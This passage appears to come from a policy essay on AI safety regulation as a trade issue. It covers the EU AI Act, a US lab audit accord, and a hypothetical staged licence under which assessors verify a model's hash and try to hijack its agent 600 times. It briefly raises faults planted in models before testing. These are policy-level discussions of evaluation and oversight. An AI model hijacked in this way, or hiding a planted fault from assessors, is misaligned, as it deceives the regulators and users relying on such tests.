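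Governments have started to treat this as a normal part of AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes criteria on whether a country's accreditation body belongs to IAF or ILAC arrangements and whether its compliance reviews or market-access rules cover foreign AI services. Actual recognition of AI safety tests is further off. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that Norway and Britain had signed a statement on November 12 about closer work on model testing. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), the statement is non-binding and a more specific memorandum is to follow.

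Countries can recognize each other's measurements without agreeing on everything. Norway could accept a British figure for how often attempts to hijack a model succeed, and apply its own limit to it. This works for harms that both countries define in the same way, but not for political content, where a Chinese laboratory would count a refusal as a success and a British one might count it as a fault.

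Recognizing each other's safety tests can also create a trade barrier. If only ten allied countries take part, an American developer needs one test to sell in all ten, while a Chinese developer needs ten tests. Trager and colleagues say such clubs have an advantage because friendly governments share information more readily, but they expect other countries to regard the clubs' standards as less legitimate. Members could reduce this problem by accepting results from any laboratory that passes the same checks, including laboratories in China.

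### The EU AI Act and the American complaint

The European Union already applies the same rules to general-purpose models wherever they come from. Under its AI Act, any developer whose model reaches users in the EU must document the model, summarize its training data, respect EU copyright law and give information about it to the companies that build on it. The Act sets stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it treats as a "systemic risk".

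American critics call the Act a trade barrier. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) notes that 12 developers have probably crossed the threshold, seven of them American and one European. American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones for 0.03%. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) listed the Act among European barriers in its comments to the US trade office. It said each law on its list costs, or will probably cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year.

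These figures do not show protectionism as Sykes defines it. If American companies supply nearly all the chatbots, they will bear nearly all the cost of any rule about chatbots, just as foreign carmakers bear much of the cost of an emissions standard in a country that imports its cars. Critics would have to show that a less burdensome rule would protect Europeans equally well.

Nagrath comes closest to showing this with the fines, which depend on a company's worldwide turnover. The article cites a ceiling of 7%, the highest in the Act, but the limit for model developers is 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three percent of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 would be about $8.5 billion, almost two-thirds of the $13 billion a year it expected from its entire AI business. The EU can reply that a fine based on one small product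 line might not deter a large company. But a higher percentage of AI revenue alone might deter it just as well, without making it pay more because it also sells office software.

ITIF (2026) considers regulation legitimate when it is "neutral, evidence based, proportionate, and grounded in sound economics". The AI Act is at least neutral on its face. The American order on DeepSeek would have trouble meeting that standard because it names one company.

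The Act's neutrality is only weak evidence of good faith. Eleven foreign developers are over the threshold and only one European developer is, so a government that wanted to handicap foreign rivals could have written the same rule with little effect on its own industry. The Act's other duties are more convincing because they fall on Europeans too. From December 2027, for instance, some organizations must assess the effect on people's rights before using high-risk AI systems.

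Enforcement of the EU's rules on AI models began on August 2, 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Days before enforcement began, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies on September 1, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

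Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers, who complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it does, the Act is a fairly small barrier to foreign developers, and even smaller for dishonest ones.

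The United States could still retaliate. In July 2026 President Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The investigation is under Section 301, a law that allows retaliatory tariffs. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's model rules, so the complaint was about other laws. The Commission will be better able to defend a future fine on an American developer under those rules if it has published the test results and applied the same test to European and Chinese models.

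### Could the American audits become a test for everyone?

The United States may be creating the basis of a neutral test by accident. In late September 2026 six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 they agreed to deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31 each company will have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

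This is more than American companies had agreed to before, and it costs them something, so it is some evidence that the administration's concern about safety is not only about China. But the auditors have no deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one, because an auditor that a company selects, pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

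The controls are also meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Any developer's agents could do this, so the same audit would make sense for a foreign company that offers agents in the United States. To turn the accord into a test for all developers, the administration would have to publish one standard, decide which auditors are qualified and let foreign developers hire them on the same terms. A Chinese or French company that passed could then sell to federal agencies, at least for ordinary uses.

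The accord could just as easily become a barrier. If agencies bought only from companies that had signed it, and the White House invited only American companies to sign, the audits would keep out foreign models however safe they were. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. If it did, it would have to decide whether to admit foreign companies. Congress could also decide this. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The bill would put the board in the Commerce Department, so foreign developers would have the same reason to doubt its independence as they have to doubt CAISI's.

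### A staged licence for a foreign chatbot

Suppose Lumen, a company from country X, wants to sell a chatbot in country Y. The chatbot can also act as an agent that reads a customer's email and pays invoices. Country Y requires a licence for every hosted model above a published level of ability. Norda, the largest developer in Y, needs one too. The licence comes in stages, as it did for the Mexican carriers, and supervision decreases as the provider builds a record.

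| Stage | What the provider may do | What assessors check | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (60 days at most) | Prepare for launch | Resistance to hijacking; who can read users' data | Written findings; the provider can fix the fault and reapply |
| Provisional (six months) | Serve up to 200,000 customers, but no public agencies | Monthly tests; reports of serious incidents | The limit stays until six months pass without a serious fault |
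| Full (three years, renewable) | Serve any customer, except in a few listed uses such as the power grid | Two tests a year, and one after each major update | Suspension for a stated fault; appeal decided in 30 days |

Before launch, Lumen installs its model on servers in Y. The assessors keep a copy and record its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so the assessors can later recalculate it on Lumen's servers to check whether customers are getting the model that passed. A company in Y holds the encryption keys to the customers' messages, and an auditor checks the log of everyone who has read the messages.

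The assessors then try to hijack the agent 600 times. Country Y has announced that a model passes if no more than 20 of the attacks succeed. A model that is hijacked by 2% of such attacks will pass about 99% of the time, and one that is hijacked by 5% will pass about 3% of the time.

The attacks should differ as much as possible, for the same reason that FMCSA needed more carriers and not just more inspections. Suppose the assessors use 60 methods with ten variants of each, and results for variants of the same method have a correlation of 0.05, as inspections of the same carrier did in the truck illustration. The 600 attacks then provide as much information as about 414 independent ones (600 ÷ 1.45), and the chance that the 5% model passes roughly doubles.

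Lumen fails the test with 31 successful attacks, fixes the weakness and passes two months later with 14. Then Norda fails with 24. Norda has two million customers, and its managers tell the minister that a suspension would disrupt the whole economy. If the minister excuses Norda, the licence becomes a disguised restriction, and Lumen has a strong case under the reasoning of the clove cigarette ruling. Giving Norda a short period for repairs would be reasonable if Lumen could have had one too. If the minister suspends Norda's agent until it passes, the suspension will give foreign governments better evidence of Y's sincerity than any statement could.

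Several features of the licence correct faults in the truck programs:

- **Evidence about the risky use.** Most participating trucks stayed near the border, so officials learned little about long trips. Lumen's early customers might similarly use it mostly to write letters. The assessors therefore test it on invoices and passwords throughout, through ordinary customer accounts, so that Lumen cannot recognize the tests.
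- **Equal scrutiny.** The participants had about 20 times as many inspections per truck as American carriers, which made the results hard to compare. Lumen and Norda get the same number of tests at each stage.
- **No prediction about other companies.** FMCSA tried to judge future Mexican carriers from 15 participants. Country Y judges each model on its own results, so a small number of applicants does not invalidate them.
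- **Secure funding.** Congress ended the first truck project by cutting off its money. Country Y sets aside five years of funding when it passes the law, and existing licences run to their end date even if parliament lets the scheme expire.
- **Lasting outside review.** The independent panel on the 2007 project worked for only one year. A panel with a member from a third country reviews the licences for all five.

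A provider can replace a hosted AI model overnight, and FMCSA's experience with trucks offers no precedent for such sudden changes. Lumen has to give ten days' notice of a major update so that the assessors can repeat their tests. It can release urgent repairs at once, and the assessors test them afterwards.

### Objections to conditional admission

A licence needs a holder, and nobody is responsible for every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Country Y could instead license the companies that host such models for others. A cloud company in Y that offered DeepSeek's model would have to test the version it runs, add filters if necessary and answer for failures. DeepSeek would not have to do anything. The licences would not cover private copies, but a ban would not reach most of those either.

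Trager and colleagues would go further, with licences that require developers to prevent forbidden kinds of fine-tuning and unauthorized copying of model weights. A developer that publishes its weights could hardly comply. The rule would apply to developers from every country, but in practice it would forbid publishing powerful models, and at present it would mostly affect Chinese companies. A government that wanted such a rule would have to show that the danger from published weights justifies the burden, and apply the rule to American open-weight models as well.

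Supporters of origin-based rules object that no test can detect an order that X's government has not yet given. Country Y can partly answer this objection by limiting people's power to carry out such an order. It can require that nobody subject to secret foreign orders be able to read customers' messages or change the running model without a second person's approval. That would cover Norda's engineers in X as well as Lumen's.

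The objection is stronger for faults that someone planted before the test. In the earlier illustration, a rival's model that had passed weak tests still had a 2.6% chance of a hidden fault, compared with 0.05% for a domestic one. That difference is a good reason to keep Lumen out of the army and the power grid because of its origin, and Y should say so openly. Y can review these exclusions as tests improve. They would be easier to believe as safety measures than a general ban because they would do much less for Norda's sales.

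Strict tests can also favour large firms. If each applicant paid $300,000 for its test, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend 30% of it, and a company with $1 billion would spend 0.03%. With a fee of 0.1% of revenue, the start-up would pay $1,000 and the larger company $1 million, and large companies' fees could fund small companies' tests. Large firms would still find the paperwork easier. Country Y could exempt weaker models, but it should base the exemption on what a model can do, not the computation used to train it. Trager and colleagues point out that a fixed computation limit becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve more with the same computation.

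The hardest objection is that rival states will not accept inspection. Trager and colleagues expect governments with leading companies to fear that inspectors would learn valuable training methods, or that hackers would steal them from the inspectors' files. They would therefore let each country inspect its own companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that an international agency do the monitoring and inspecting. If China inspected its own companies, the United States would have to trust a Chinese regulator, and the dispute exists because it does not. An international agency would need Chinese and American companies to open their laboratories to it.

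A country can avoid much of this by inspecting only what is sold there. FMCSA had to send auditors into Mexico, but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without visiting Z.ai. A closed model would be harder to inspect because it is kept on foreign servers. OpenAI would probably refuse to hand its parameters to a Chinese regulator, and Lumen might refuse to install its model in Y. Assessors from a country that both sides trust could hold a copy of the model and report only the results. If Lumen still refused, Y could at least show that it had offered Lumen the same test Norda had to take.
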